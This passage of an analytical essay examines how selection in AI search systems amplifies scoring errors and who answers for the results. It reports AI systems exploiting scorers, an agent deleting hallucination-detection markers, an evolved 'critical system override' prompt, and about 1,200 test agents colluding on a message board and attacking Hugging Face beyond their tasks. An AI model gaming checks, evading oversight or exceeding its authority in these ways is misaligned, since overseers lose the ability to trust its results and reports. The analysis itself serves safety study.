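Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution, but a bug in scoring code can add almost any amount to a score. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 triggers a bug that adds 50 points to its score, regardless of its true value. A batch of 100 contains such a candidate about 10% of the time, and a batch of 1,000 about 63% of the time. If there is exactly one in the batch, it wins, and its true value is on average 0, the same as for a candidate picked at random. Searching 1,000 candidates instead of 100 therefore lowers the winner's average true value from about 1.6 to about 1.0.

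With a fixed bonus of 50 points, a much longer search would find several candidates that exploit the flaw and choose the best of them, so true value would partly recover. It need not recover if there is always a bigger flaw to find. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for errors with a heavy tail, which means that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. They keep only candidates that score at least *t* and let *t* rise. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then

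> E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞.

If the measure's error has a heavy enough tail, making selection stricter eventually does no better than choosing at random, because an enormous score is far more likely to come from an ordinary candidate with an enormous error than from a large amount of both true value and error. If the error has a light enough tail, as in the normal distribution, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected candidates keeps rising as selection gets stricter.

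Kwa and colleagues mainly study the training of language models on human ratings, where developers penalise a model for moving far from its starting point. They show that this penalty can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. The model can then reach an arbitrarily high reward while barely moving from its starting point and becoming no more useful. This is probably a warning for designers who rely on small edits to stop a search from exploiting errors in its measure, although the theorem is about the probabilities of a model's outputs, not edits to programs.

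To see what kind of error real evaluators make, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which are language models trained to predict human ratings. The models' scores for tens of thousands of passages of text mostly looked close to normally distributed, which suggests light tails. But Kwa and colleagues also point out that error and true value are probably not independent in practice, so their reassuring theorem may not apply even when the tails are light. Reward models are also a poor guide to buggy scoring code, where one wrong line can produce a score that no candidate could reach without exploiting the bug.

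### AlphaEvolve and its verifiers

The best documented examples come from a project that ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. The project's paper, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), reports a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system found loopholes in the set-up instead of real solutions.

AlphaEvolve exploited a flaw in its scoring code on the first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried. The task was to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself, relative to the function's total size. Mathematicians had already proved that this quantity cannot exceed 0.411. The scoring code estimated the overlaps numerically, and AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a highly irregular function for which the estimate was badly wrong. The exploit was detected because the scores were above the proven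 limit. Georgiev and colleagues would now restrict the search to simple step functions, which worked on similar problems.

In another problem, the goal was to find a polygon in which every corner is exactly the same distance from four other corners. Tao (2025) recalls in *math discovery at scale* that the first verifier accepted distances that were equal up to a very small rounding error. AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, so that the differences between the distances fell within that error. The team rewrote the score to penalise very short sides. The search then found polygons in which every corner is the same distance from three others, which mathematicians already knew to exist, but none with four.

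In the third example, the arithmetic was correct but the score was flawed. A network with a given share of its possible links must contain at least a certain share of its possible triangles, and mathematicians know the exact curve relating this minimum to the share of links. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve to rediscover the curve by finding 100 networks, each of which gives one point on a graph. They joined the points with straight lines and asked for the smallest area underneath. But the true curve bulges upwards in places, so a straight line between two points on it can run below the curve, where no network can be. AlphaEvolve spaced its points to cut off as much of the bulges as possible, and got an area smaller than the true minimum. Once the team replaced the straight lines with a bound they could prove, the search converged on the right curve.

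In the first and third examples, people could recognise the exploit because theory had already established the best possible score. Open-ended research often has no such known limit. If a flaw raised the score by 2% on an unsolved problem, the result would look like a modest discovery, and somebody would have to examine the construction itself to find the flaw.

Despite the exploits, AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of the 67 problems and equalled it for 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Careful scoring also worked for the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can get round a corner in a corridor. The team gave credit only for parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the move, and AlphaEvolve came within 0.02% of the proven optimum. But Tao describes the human effort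 needed to build a verifier that resists exploitation as "non-trivial", and this was in mathematics, where people can say exactly what they want.

### Code that passes its own tests

In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write faster code for Nvidia's graphics processors. The selector measured speed and required the new code to give the same answers as the old. Sakana reported that some programs ran 10 to 100 times faster. Outside programmers tried the published code and found that some of the gains were not real. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had bypassed the correctness check by exploiting a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory.

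The Sakana case shows how a heavy-tailed error can look like an impressive result. Making a program 20% faster is ordinary engineering. Making it 100 times faster is usually very hard, unless the program skips the work it is supposed to do, which can produce almost any speed. The most impressive results therefore need the most checking. In this case, outsiders checked the results after publication, which they could do only because Sakana had released the code.

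The Darwin Gödel Machine had a fault closer to a safety problem. Its self-rewriting agents sometimes hallucinated the use of a tool, for example by reporting the results of a test they had never run. The evaluation detected this through markers in the agents' logs. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reports that one descendant agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, which left the hallucinations undetected. The score could not reveal this, but a person could read the change in the agent's code.

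The mathematical exploits used inputs that the scoring code handled badly, without changing the code. The agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine changed part of the measuring system, which it could do because the markers were in code the search could edit. A designer can prevent this second kind of failure more easily than the first, by not letting the search edit anything the selector relies on.

None of these cases shows that a component wanted to deceive anyone. A language model may well recognise a loophole, and a capable one could look for loopholes deliberately, which would make exploits more common. But the search would keep an exploit found by accident just as readily, and would then show it to the model as an example of a high-scoring program. Exploits can therefore persist even if models find them only occasionally, provided the selector rewards them every time.

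### When there is no fixed goal

All these systems had a definite target. An advocate of open-ended search could reply that Goodhart's law does not apply to a system that only generates new things, because there is no goal for the measure to misrepresent.

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, give the means to answer this by separating three levels at which a search can pursue something:

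- The **ideal objective** is what the experimenter actually hopes for, which normally includes not causing harm.
- The **explicit incentives** are what the algorithm rewards.
- The **agent incentives** are what the resulting agents themselves pursue, if the search produces agents that can learn.

In biological evolution, for instance, the explicit incentive is to survive and reproduce. The agent incentives are desires such as hunger, which once helped people survive but now leads many to overeat. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine an experimenter who runs an evolution-like search hoping to produce beneficial general intelligence. That outcome is the ideal objective, but a reward for surviving and reproducing does not measure it.

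A search without a fixed goal therefore still has an ideal objective and explicit incentives, and they are usually further apart than in AlphaEvolve. A mathematician who wants a dense packing of circles can score the packing, but an experimenter who wants useful inventions and rewards novelty, or rewards environments on which agents differ as POET does, hopes that this will eventually lead to something useful. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the experimenter to someone who regulates an economy, and suggest that this indirectness may make open-ended search harder to control than search with a direct objective.

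Without a single true value V, the earlier calculation of how much of a winner's score is error no longer works. The calculation about harm still works because it requires only a score and a side effect. If novel chemical designs tend to be slightly more toxic than familiar ones, a selector that keeps the most novel designs will collect toxic ones, regardless of what its makers wanted to find.

One advantage of selecting for novelty is that the search has to move on from an exploit once it stops being novel, whereas a search for high scores can keep refining the same exploit for a thousand rounds. But the search for novelty may only move on to a different flaw, and an archive of varied exploits is harder to clean up than one with a single kind.

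Evidence from biology is mixed. Ecoffet and colleagues mention that breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations, which is encouraging, but those breeders selected directly for tameness. People who released cane toads in Australia to control a pest relied on an ecosystem to produce the result they wanted. The toads did great ecological damage and had no effect on the pest. Population designs are probably safer the more directly they select for the desired trait, as the fox breeders did, but this also makes them less open-ended.

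Ecoffet and colleagues also question whether agents should strictly obey the explicit incentives. Much of what people value, such as art and justice, comes from pursuing things other than reproduction. If the explicit incentive is only a crude stand-in, agents that depart from it might serve the ideal objective better or worse, and nothing in the search makes either outcome more likely. In a population of tools that do not learn or pursue anything, the third level, what the agents themselves pursue, hardly exists. This is an advantage of bounded components, because it leaves only the gap between the ideal objective and the explicit incentive, instead of two gaps.

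### Judges that learn

Nobody can write a formula for how interesting an idea is, so some designs use a language model to judge this. OMNI, which Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune introduced in 2023, uses one to select worthwhile tasks from those an agent could learn next. Ecoffet and colleagues had earlier suggested guiding open-ended search with models trained on human preferences, because having people judge every candidate quickly becomes too expensive.

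A learned judge assesses quality somewhat as a person would, which helps it reject obvious rubbish. A program that puts all the corners of a polygon in one place might get past a rounding check but not past a judge that could see the picture. But the judge's weaknesses are harder to list in advance. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, a survey (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026), cites evidence that when language models are used as judges, their ratings are affected by writing style and by the order in which they see the answers. A search that makes thousands of attempts will tend to drift towards whatever style the judge overrates.

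A search can also find text that manipulates a judge of this kind. In one experiment by Georgiev and colleagues, AlphaEvolve evolved questions for a logic puzzle in which a weaker language model played the characters. The winning question, which readers of Tao's post pointed out, announced a "critical system override" and ordered the character to tell the truth. It earned a perfect score without solving the puzzle as intended. The weaker model wasn't judging the answers, but a judge that reads the candidates' text would be open to the same trick.

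Interest is particularly hard to measure because it depends on what the observer has already seen. A judge that never changes will keep rewarding ideas that people stopped finding new long ago. Updating the judge solves that problem but creates another, because its criteria can change in the process. Gong and colleagues call this change *evaluator drift*. They use *selection distortion* for cases where a biased evaluator keeps the wrong candidates, which can happen even if the evaluator is fixed.

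An evaluator's errors can grow if developers revise it using results it selected earlier. Imagine a judge that slightly overrates confident research reports. It keeps the confident ones, and developers use them to teach its next version what a good report looks like. The new version gives confidence more weight, and the more cautious reports that might have corrected the mistake are no longer in the archive. Gong and colleagues warn that this process may reinforce blind spots, and they call for independent testing of what the evaluator accepts. They present this as a risk to investigate. They cite systems in which models judge their own outputs, but don't show that any of them has gone through the whole cycle.

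### Getting to the wrong place sooner

Lo and Zhao use a mathematical model to study what faster search does when the target is mistaken. Individuals choose between two actions, and in each generation the environment randomly determines which one succeeds. A population grows fastest in the long run when the share of members choosing each action equals that action's chance of success. In their main example, the first action's chance of success moves permanently from 40% to 60%, so a population used to the old conditions has to adapt.

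One group in the population adapts by directed search. In every generation it creates variants of its behaviour, an evaluator picks the one closest to a target, and learning closes part of the gap that remains between that variant and the target. With the correct target of 60%, even a single variant per generation recovers 99% of the lost growth in about 6 generations. Natural selection alone needs about 145 generations, starting from a population in which only one individual in 10,000 already has the right behaviour.

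Now suppose the evaluator's target is 55%. Lo and Zhao prove that the group approaches this wrong target as quickly as it would the right one, and that more variants get it there sooner. Progress is excellent by the evaluator's measure, but the true loss never falls to zero.

In the model, the population as a whole can still recover because the rare individuals with the right behaviour have slightly more offspring, but Lo and Zhao's formulas imply that recovery is very slow. The right behaviour would take about 1,800 generations to spread from one individual in 10,000 to half the population, and about 580 more to remove 99% of the remaining loss. A target closer to the truth reduces growth less in each generation but takes longer to correct, so the total growth lost before the right behaviour takes over is about the same.

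The theorem is not very surprising, because a system that moves towards whatever target it has will reach a wrong one if that is its target. But it shows that the rescue depends on two conditions. Real outcomes, rather than the evaluator, must decide what reproduces, and a group with the right behaviour must survive throughout. AlphaEvolve's archive guarantees neither condition. It keeps programs for their scores and variety, not for how well they work in use, and it may drop a program that does the task properly when one that exploits the evaluator outscores it. A population is in a better position if its results go quickly into use, where people can see them fail, and somebody feeds those failures back into the selection.

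### Auditing the selector

Advocates of population designs reasonably reply that the selector is where people have the best chance of finding errors. When the criterion is explicit code, people can read it, test it and change it. A goal that training has produced inside a neural network may be just as wrong, and nobody can read it by opening a file.

Mathematicians who use AlphaEvolve describe the benefit similarly in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which explains that the evaluation code keeps the definition of success fixed during the search.

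 The mathematician's job, the same paper adds, is to design scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics".

Readable code is not enough, though. Tao and his co-authors, who include some of the best mathematicians alive, wrote their own scoring functions and still noticed the flaws only after AlphaEvolve had exploited them. A more dependable audit scores the winner again with a second evaluator whose errors are independent of the first's. In the example with 1,000 candidates, the first evaluator gives the winner 4.58. A second one with the same amount of error would give it about 2.29 on average, because the luck that helped it win doesn't carry over, and the gap between the two scores would show that the first was inflated.

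A single comparison is noisy, since the second rating varies from winner to winner with a standard deviation of about 1.2. Averaging over ten winners reduces this to about 0.4, which makes a gap of 2.3 hard to miss. The audit also depends on how similar the evaluators are and on what people do with the second rating, as these averages for the same example show:

| How the winner is chosen | First rating | Second rating | True value |
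|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluator only, independent errors | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| First evaluator only, errors with a correlation of 0.8 | 4.58 | 4.13 | 2.29 |
| Average of both ratings, independent errors | 3.97 | 3.97 | 2.65 |

In the second row, the evaluators share most of their mistakes, as two judges built on the same language model might. The winner is no better than before, but it nearly passes the audit. In the third row, the designer also uses the second evaluator to select the winner. The winner is better, worth 2.65 instead of 2.29, but the two evaluators now agree and both overrate it by 1.3, so detecting the error would take a third evaluator.

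An auditor can unintentionally become a selector. Suppose a team runs 20 separate searches, audits all 20 winners and publishes the one with the best audit rating. On average, that rating will be about 4.6, while the true value will be about 3.1. The team has chosen a better result than usual, but it no longer has a reliable estimate of how good the result is. To get one, it would need a fresh check that played no part in the choice.

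Some second checks work differently from the first, so the two are less likely to share errors. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest running a search in a simulation that takes little compute and testing the results in a more accurate one. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* stresses that its AlphaEvolve results in theoretical computer science come with proofs of correctness, which a high search score does not provide. Georgiev and colleagues took one construction as far as a formal proof that software could check line by line. A related construction in four dimensions was too difficult for their proof system, so they checked the argument by hand.

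*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) observes that a reliable evaluator gives strong grounds for accepting a result. Many fields have no such evaluator. For an economic policy or a new theory of ageing, a second evaluator may be an experiment that takes years, or another language model with many of the same blind spots as the first.

### What a single agent's training already had

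A single agent also depends on proxies. Developers train it on rewards, often from a learned reward model, and training keeps the changes that score well. Kwa and colleagues' theorems are about this setting. Every failure described here has a counterpart in single-agent training, so it would be unfair to count all of the risk from Goodhart's law against population designs.

AlphaEvolve has two layers of selection. Google's developers applied the first when they trained Gemini, and the user's evaluation function applies the second to the programs that Gemini writes. The second layer adds very heavy selection, often by a criterion that somebody wrote in a few hours, and an archive in which one exploit can become the parent of many others.

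The population design may prevent a mistake in the criterion from becoming a lasting disposition. If a reward in training favours cheating on tests, the resulting agent may cheat on other tasks too, and Gong and colleagues cite experiments in which this happened. When AlphaEvolve exploits a rounding error in a polygon problem, the user gets a useless polygon, but the language model is unchanged and the user can remove the flaw by rewriting the score. The error affects a single result rather than the agent's character, which is usually much better.

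This advantage holds only as long as the search produces results rather than reusable components. Gong and colleagues describe a coding agent that bypasses a permission check, receives a high score for finishing the task and stores the trick as a reusable skill. The skill is then used in later tasks, and a model trained on those tasks may inherit it. They recommend building security checks into the selection, so that an update that violates a permission is never kept, however well it scores. That would stop this trick, but it would not have stopped the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent, whose edit made the check itself report no problems.

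## Who answers for a direction nobody chose

Responsibility for a selector that keeps the wrong results is less clear when several firms supplied the parts, every part worked as its maker described, and the harm came from the combined result of hundreds of small steps. Somebody still wrote or approved the selector, and that person may seem the obvious one to hold responsible.

Suppose a clothing company wants a longer-lasting waterproof coating. It rents tools from three different firms: a language model that proposes compounds, a program that predicts how long each compound will last, and the software that runs the archive. The compounds that last longest also tend to irritate skin slightly more, but nobody scores irritation. After 300 rounds, the company sells jackets with the winning coating, and thousands of customers get rashes.

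"Who is responsible?" may mean who caused the rashes, who must explain them, or who must pay. Each of these questions has an answer for every component, but not for the search as a whole.

| | Each component | The course of the search |
|---|---|---|
| Who caused it? | Each supplier can list the compounds its software proposed, rated or stored | The rounds together led to an irritant, though no single round did |
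| Who must explain it? | Each supplier can show that its software worked as promised | Nobody had the job of watching where the compounds were heading |
| Who must pay? | Each supplier agreed to pay for faults in its own software, and there were none | No contract covers the combination |

The clothing company would probably have to compensate its customers, because it sold the jackets. But it could do so without anyone finding out why the search went wrong, and the next search could go wrong in the same way.

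### Many hands and learning machines

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson rejected the two usual solutions. Blaming whoever is at the top ignores what that person could influence, and "taking responsibility" can become a ritual with no consequences for the leader. Blaming the whole group fails to distinguish those who did a lot from those who did very little. He preferred to judge officials individually, by what they contributed and whether they acted knowingly and freely, and he considered ignorance a poor excuse for an official who should have known better.

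By Thompson's standard, the three software suppliers are close to blameless. They contributed to the rashes but had no reason to foresee them. The clothing company has a weaker excuse, since any company that sells jackets should consider whether they could irritate skin.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's problem to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Software errors, missing hardware safeguards and poor responses to early complaints all contributed. Nissenbaum described three further barriers to accountability: programmers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while disclaiming liability for it. She wanted clear standards of care for programmers and strict liability for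 faulty consumer software, under which the producer pays even if it wasn't negligent. She also distinguished accountability from liability, because compensating a victim doesn't make anyone answer for what happened.

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it. The maker and operator of a machine that learns may be unable, even in principle, to predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that blaming them would be unjust and that no one else could be held responsible instead. He included genetic algorithms, which evolve solutions through variation and selection, among these machines, so his argument applies directly to population designs.

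A common reply is that people can assign responsibility by role in advance. A ship's captain answers for a grounding even if somebody else was steering. Deborah Johnson's *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) makes the related argument that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on the practices people set up around a technology as well as on the technology itself. This reply is convincing about who should explain a harm and who should pay for it, because somebody can agree to do both before anything goes wrong. It does less to answer Matthias on blame, since accepting a role doesn't give a person the ability to foresee what a machine will do.

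Organisations also answer for results that no member intended. Shen and colleagues based their lending task on the Countrywide case, in which the US Department of Justice alleged that the company gave its loan officers and brokers wide discretion over prices, and that more than 200,000 Black and Hispanic borrowers were worse off as a result. The company paid the settlement, which did not depend on finding an employee who had planned the overall pattern.

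But a population of AI tools, unlike a company, has no money, address or officers whom a court can question, so the comparison works only if some person or firm is responsible for the whole population.

### How small choices add up to a direction

A population can acquire a direction through path dependence, meaning that early events, including chance ones, strongly affect the outcome. In a simple model, the coating archive starts with one compound from each of two chemical families, and the two score equally well. In each round, the software picks a parent at random from the archive and adds one new compound from the same family.

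Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. After 98 rounds, the archive holds 100 compounds, and every split from 1–99 to 99–1 is equally likely. In 40 of these 99 splits, one family makes up at least 80 of the compounds, so there is about a 40% chance that one family will dominate even though neither ever scored better.

The earliest rounds affect the final shares most. The first pick raises the chosen family's expected final share from a half to two thirds. If the archive is evenly split after 50 rounds, the next pick raises it only from 26/52 to 27/53, less than one percentage point. The software makes both picks by the same rule, and neither looks like a decision about strategy.

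Dominance by one family would be harmless if the families were alike in every way that matters. But if one irritates skin more than the others, it will hold at least 80% of the archive in about one search in five. The economist W. Brian Arthur used processes of this kind to explain how a technology can take over a market without being better than its rivals.

Real archives are more complicated. AlphaEvolve's rule favours variety, which should pull the shares back towards balance. Buyers who copy each other would push a market further towards what is already popular. A real difference in scores would usually outweigh chance in the long run.

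The urn also weakens Matthias's argument. Nobody can predict which family will take over, but whoever writes the rule can work out in advance that one often will. We could reasonably expect that person to check both families for side effects before the search begins, or to run the search several times and compare the results.

### Processes that survive a change of agents

A path-dependent search inside one company has an owner who can stop it. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch discusses processes that no owner can stop, which he calls "robust agent-agnostic processes". They are agent-agnostic because people can describe them without saying which agents carry them out, and robust because they continue when individual agents change or drop out.

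Critch illustrates this with a story about a "production web". Companies adopt software that automates management, and those that automate most grow fastest. They increasingly trade with each other, and people can no longer follow this trade well enough to judge whether it benefits humans. A board that tried to slow its company down would lose business to the others. Eventually, the companies use up resources that people need to survive but machines do not. Replacing any one company would change very little, because another would take over its role.

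In the discussion of the essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that the story seems to need AI systems that fail their own users. If people's systems served them well, those systems would warn them about the danger and help them keep control of their property. This is a strong objection to the most extreme version of the story, but it is weaker against the competitive pressure, because a warning doesn't help an owner who would lose out to competitors by acting on it alone. Critch's processes also last only as long as the rules around them allow. For example, countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, even though any manufacturer that stopped alone would have lost sales to its competitors.

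*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, extends the concern from companies to whole societies. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and create. If AI systems take over these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve people, and voting or spending may not make up for the loss. The changes could also reinforce each other, for instance if automated companies use their wealth to influence the laws that govern them. This can happen even if no AI system seeks power, and each decision to replace a person can make sense to whoever makes it.

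One objection is that people can keep influence without being economically useful. Pensioners vote, own property and have considerable political power in many countries, but they live among workers who expect to retire one day and so have a reason to protect pensions. Governments funded by oil depend less on their taxpayers, and many give their citizens little say. Yet Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that institutions can survive the loss of an economic incentive if they are strong enough beforehand, which would make gradual disempowerment a serious risk but not inevitable.

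Both arguments apply mainly to open markets of AI agents. Little in them applies to a population that one firm runs for one purpose, except that competition may give the firm a reason not to interfere with the population.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Responsibility would be easier to divide if people could trace every bad result to the component that caused it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models can do this. They collected 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating AI agents and asked experts to find the "decisive error" in each. This is the earliest error whose correction, with the later steps adjusted to match, would turn the failure into a success.

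Three experts spent about 84 hours identifying the agent and step responsible for failures, or nearly half an hour each, and were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their answers. The best automated method for naming the agent was right in 53.5% of cases. The best for naming the step was right in 14.2%, compared with about 12% for random guessing. On the longest records, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy in naming the step fell to almost zero.

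Newer methods do much better. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) used a model to turn each record into a map of which agent's work influenced which. A second agent then followed the map backwards from the failure, checking each link against the original record. The table compares their results with Zhang and colleagues' best. In both cases, the method wasn't given the correct answer to the original task.

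| What the method had to name | Random guess | Best in 2025 | Influence graphs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, in automatically generated systems | 29.1% | 51.1% | 71.2% |
| Step, in automatically generated systems | 19.1% | 16.6% | 55.2% |
| Agent, in a hand-built system | 12.0% | 53.4% | 63.8% |
| Step, in a hand-built system | 4.2% | 8.8% | 29.3% |

Much of the improvement comes from better models. Claude Opus 5 found the right step in 46.4% of the generated systems' failures from the plain record alone. But an insurer that relied on the best result in the table would still bill the wrong component in nearly three cases out of ten. Zhang and colleagues found that the methods are more useful in aggregate. Across many failures, even the early methods correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive error. Firms could perhaps share costs on that basis without settling every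 case.

Some failures may have no single culprit. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked the faulty steps in 289 records and disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. They often had different ideas of what the agents should have done. One expert might expect a web search first, while another might accept starting with code. The paper also reports that language models do better than earlier tests suggested if they can give several answers, each with a reason.

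Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied failures by single agents in simulated customer service. They replayed each failed run to find the action after which success became impossible, and found one in only 66 of 596 runs. In most of the others, the agent gave up while the task was still achievable. By convention, these failures are attributed to the step where the agent gave up, so always choosing the last step can score well without any analysis of the run. The study did not test populations of agents, but its result is a reason not to assume that every failure has a decisive step.

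A decisive error is even harder to find in a drifting population, because the population can drift without any error. In the urn model, every pick followed the rule, so no pick needs correcting. An investigator could identify the picks that mattered most, but would still have to explain why anyone should have made them differently.

### What 1,200 agents did in July 2026

The clearest recent case of AI agents together doing something no person had chosen is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to exploit software weaknesses, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to communicate on a shared message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages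 and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

Many of the agents had tasks that the test's builders had unintentionally made impossible. They looked for a way to get a passing score anyway, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version had no such check, so many already had answers that would have passed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack did not improve their scores.

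The agents' collective direction was partly planned and partly accidental. One agent became a coordinator and handed out around 10% of all assignments while it was active. In METR's random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work traceable to this coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to help the others. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined the attack, many after recognising that it was outside their task. A few refused. One agent hesitated over whether an action was authorised, then went ahead when another agent, which had no authority to approve it, posted "GO".

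These agents could plan, use tools and work for long periods, so they were not bounded tools, and the incident provides little evidence about what a population of short calls to a model would do. It is more relevant to the part of P3 about reach, because OpenAI had designed the agents to be separate and that separation failed. That part of P3 depends on components being unable to pool their information or access.

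Several parties contributed to the outcome. The test contained impossible tasks, a supplier's software had undiscovered flaws, and OpenAI had not turned on its usual monitoring of agents' reasoning for these tests. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded complicated forms of cheating, and that these had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model.

The human response had a similar problem. Each group dealt with the problem it saw, but nobody put the warnings together in time. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to the test and to the agents' use of a message board. OpenAI's technical report says the on-call staff advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary. On 5 July, after an outage, responders began removing the agents'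 access and rebuilding the affected system. The leaders in charge did not realise how significant the message board was, and testing resumed two days later.

OpenAI accepted responsibility and wrote that the incident "should never have occurred", but it took longer to explain what had happened. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its own involvement on 21 July. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions that week because the company was still investigating, under the oversight of its Safety and Security Committee. The full reports followed on 26 August.

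OpenAI let outsiders examine the agents' behaviour, but not everything that led to it. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at the company and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI agreed to the investigation's seven questions and could remove confidential details, though METR says the removals hid nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards had worked or whether OpenAI's remedies were adequate. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations that would trace such behaviour to particular training runs and test whether a developer's remedies address the causes.

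Payment is the least settled of the three questions. The plan of action in OpenAI's technical report covers security, monitoring, alignment and incident response, but not compensation. In it, OpenAI promises to specify who must respond to misaligned behaviour, who may stop a run and who may approve a restart. These are sensible changes that assign responsibility by role after an incident in which the roles were unclear. Assigning responsibility was relatively easy here because one company ran all the agents and held the records. If the agents had belonged to 50 companies, it would have been much harder to establish who owed an explanation.

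### Legal responsibility for combined components

The European Union's AI Act places most duties on the "provider" of an AI system, usually the firm that develops it and offers it under its own name. The "deployer", which uses the system at work, has fewer duties. The strictest requirements, which do not apply yet, are for high-risk uses such as deciding who gets credit.

Article 25 deals with high-risk systems that combine several firms' work. A firm becomes the provider if it puts its name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another system in a way that makes it high-risk. Component suppliers must agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access it needs. Suppliers of free, open-source components are generally exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The Act therefore concentrates responsibility on whoever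 offers the combination, which is a reasonable answer to the problem of many hands.

People affected by certain high-risk decisions, such as a loan refusal, can also ask the deployer to explain the system's role. But the Act doesn't cover systems that firms develop and use solely for scientific research, and a search for jacket coatings probably wouldn't count as high-risk in any case.

Compensation comes mainly from other laws. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the clothing company would have to pay for injuries from a defective jacket even if it had been careful. It could escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, but an ordinary skin test would probably have revealed this one. The software suppliers' programs helped to design the jacket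 but are not part of it, so customers would probably have to prove that a supplier was negligent. Such claims depend on national law, because the European Commission has withdrawn a proposal that would have made them easier for harm involving AI.

The outcome changes if the product itself contains AI components from several firms, as a household robot might. The directive treats software as a product, so the maker of the robot and the maker of a defective component can both be liable, and an injured person can claim the full amount from either. But a component maker can defend itself by showing that the fault lies in the design of the whole product. Similarly, in many US states, a component maker is liable if its component was defective or if it substantially participated in an integration that made the product defective.

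These rules work fairly well for populations of bounded tools as long as somebody sells the combination. They work much less well for the patchwork that Tomašev and colleagues describe, in which agents from many companies find each other and cooperate on a single job. Nobody sells that network as a product, and each firm can blame the combination. An injured person might sue whoever started the job, but the person who started it may have asked only for a simple result. Product liability also mostly covers injury and property damage, so it offers very little help against the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

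### A named owner for the selector

An obvious remedy is to name someone, before a search begins, who will answer for the selector. British banking has a precedent. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Banks now must record which senior manager is responsible for each area, and regulators can act against a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in theirs.

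In the coating search, the owner could read the scoring rule, see every compound in the archive and trace its ancestors. They could not know in advance which chemical family would take over, and they would know nothing about irritation unless somebody measured it. If the software tried 10,000 compounds a day, spending one minute on each would take the owner about 167 hours, so they would have to look at samples and trends instead.

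An owner could add most by watching for trends, because checks on individual rounds can easily miss them. Suppose irritation rises by 0.5% of the safe limit per round, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of that limit. The difference between two measurements then has an error of about 14%, so comparing each round with the previous one would not reveal the rise. After 100 rounds, the total rise is 50% of the limit, about 3.5 times that error. An owner who kept a sample from the first round and compared later compounds with it would almost certainly notice the change.

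The owner also needs the authority to change what the search has already kept. Suppose 90 of 100 compounds in the archive belong to the irritating family. If the owner rewrites the score so that the search adds only compounds from the other family, balancing the archive would still take 80 rounds. Removing old compounds would be faster, but it would discard useful work and might delay the product, so a junior employee with the title of owner might not dare to do it.

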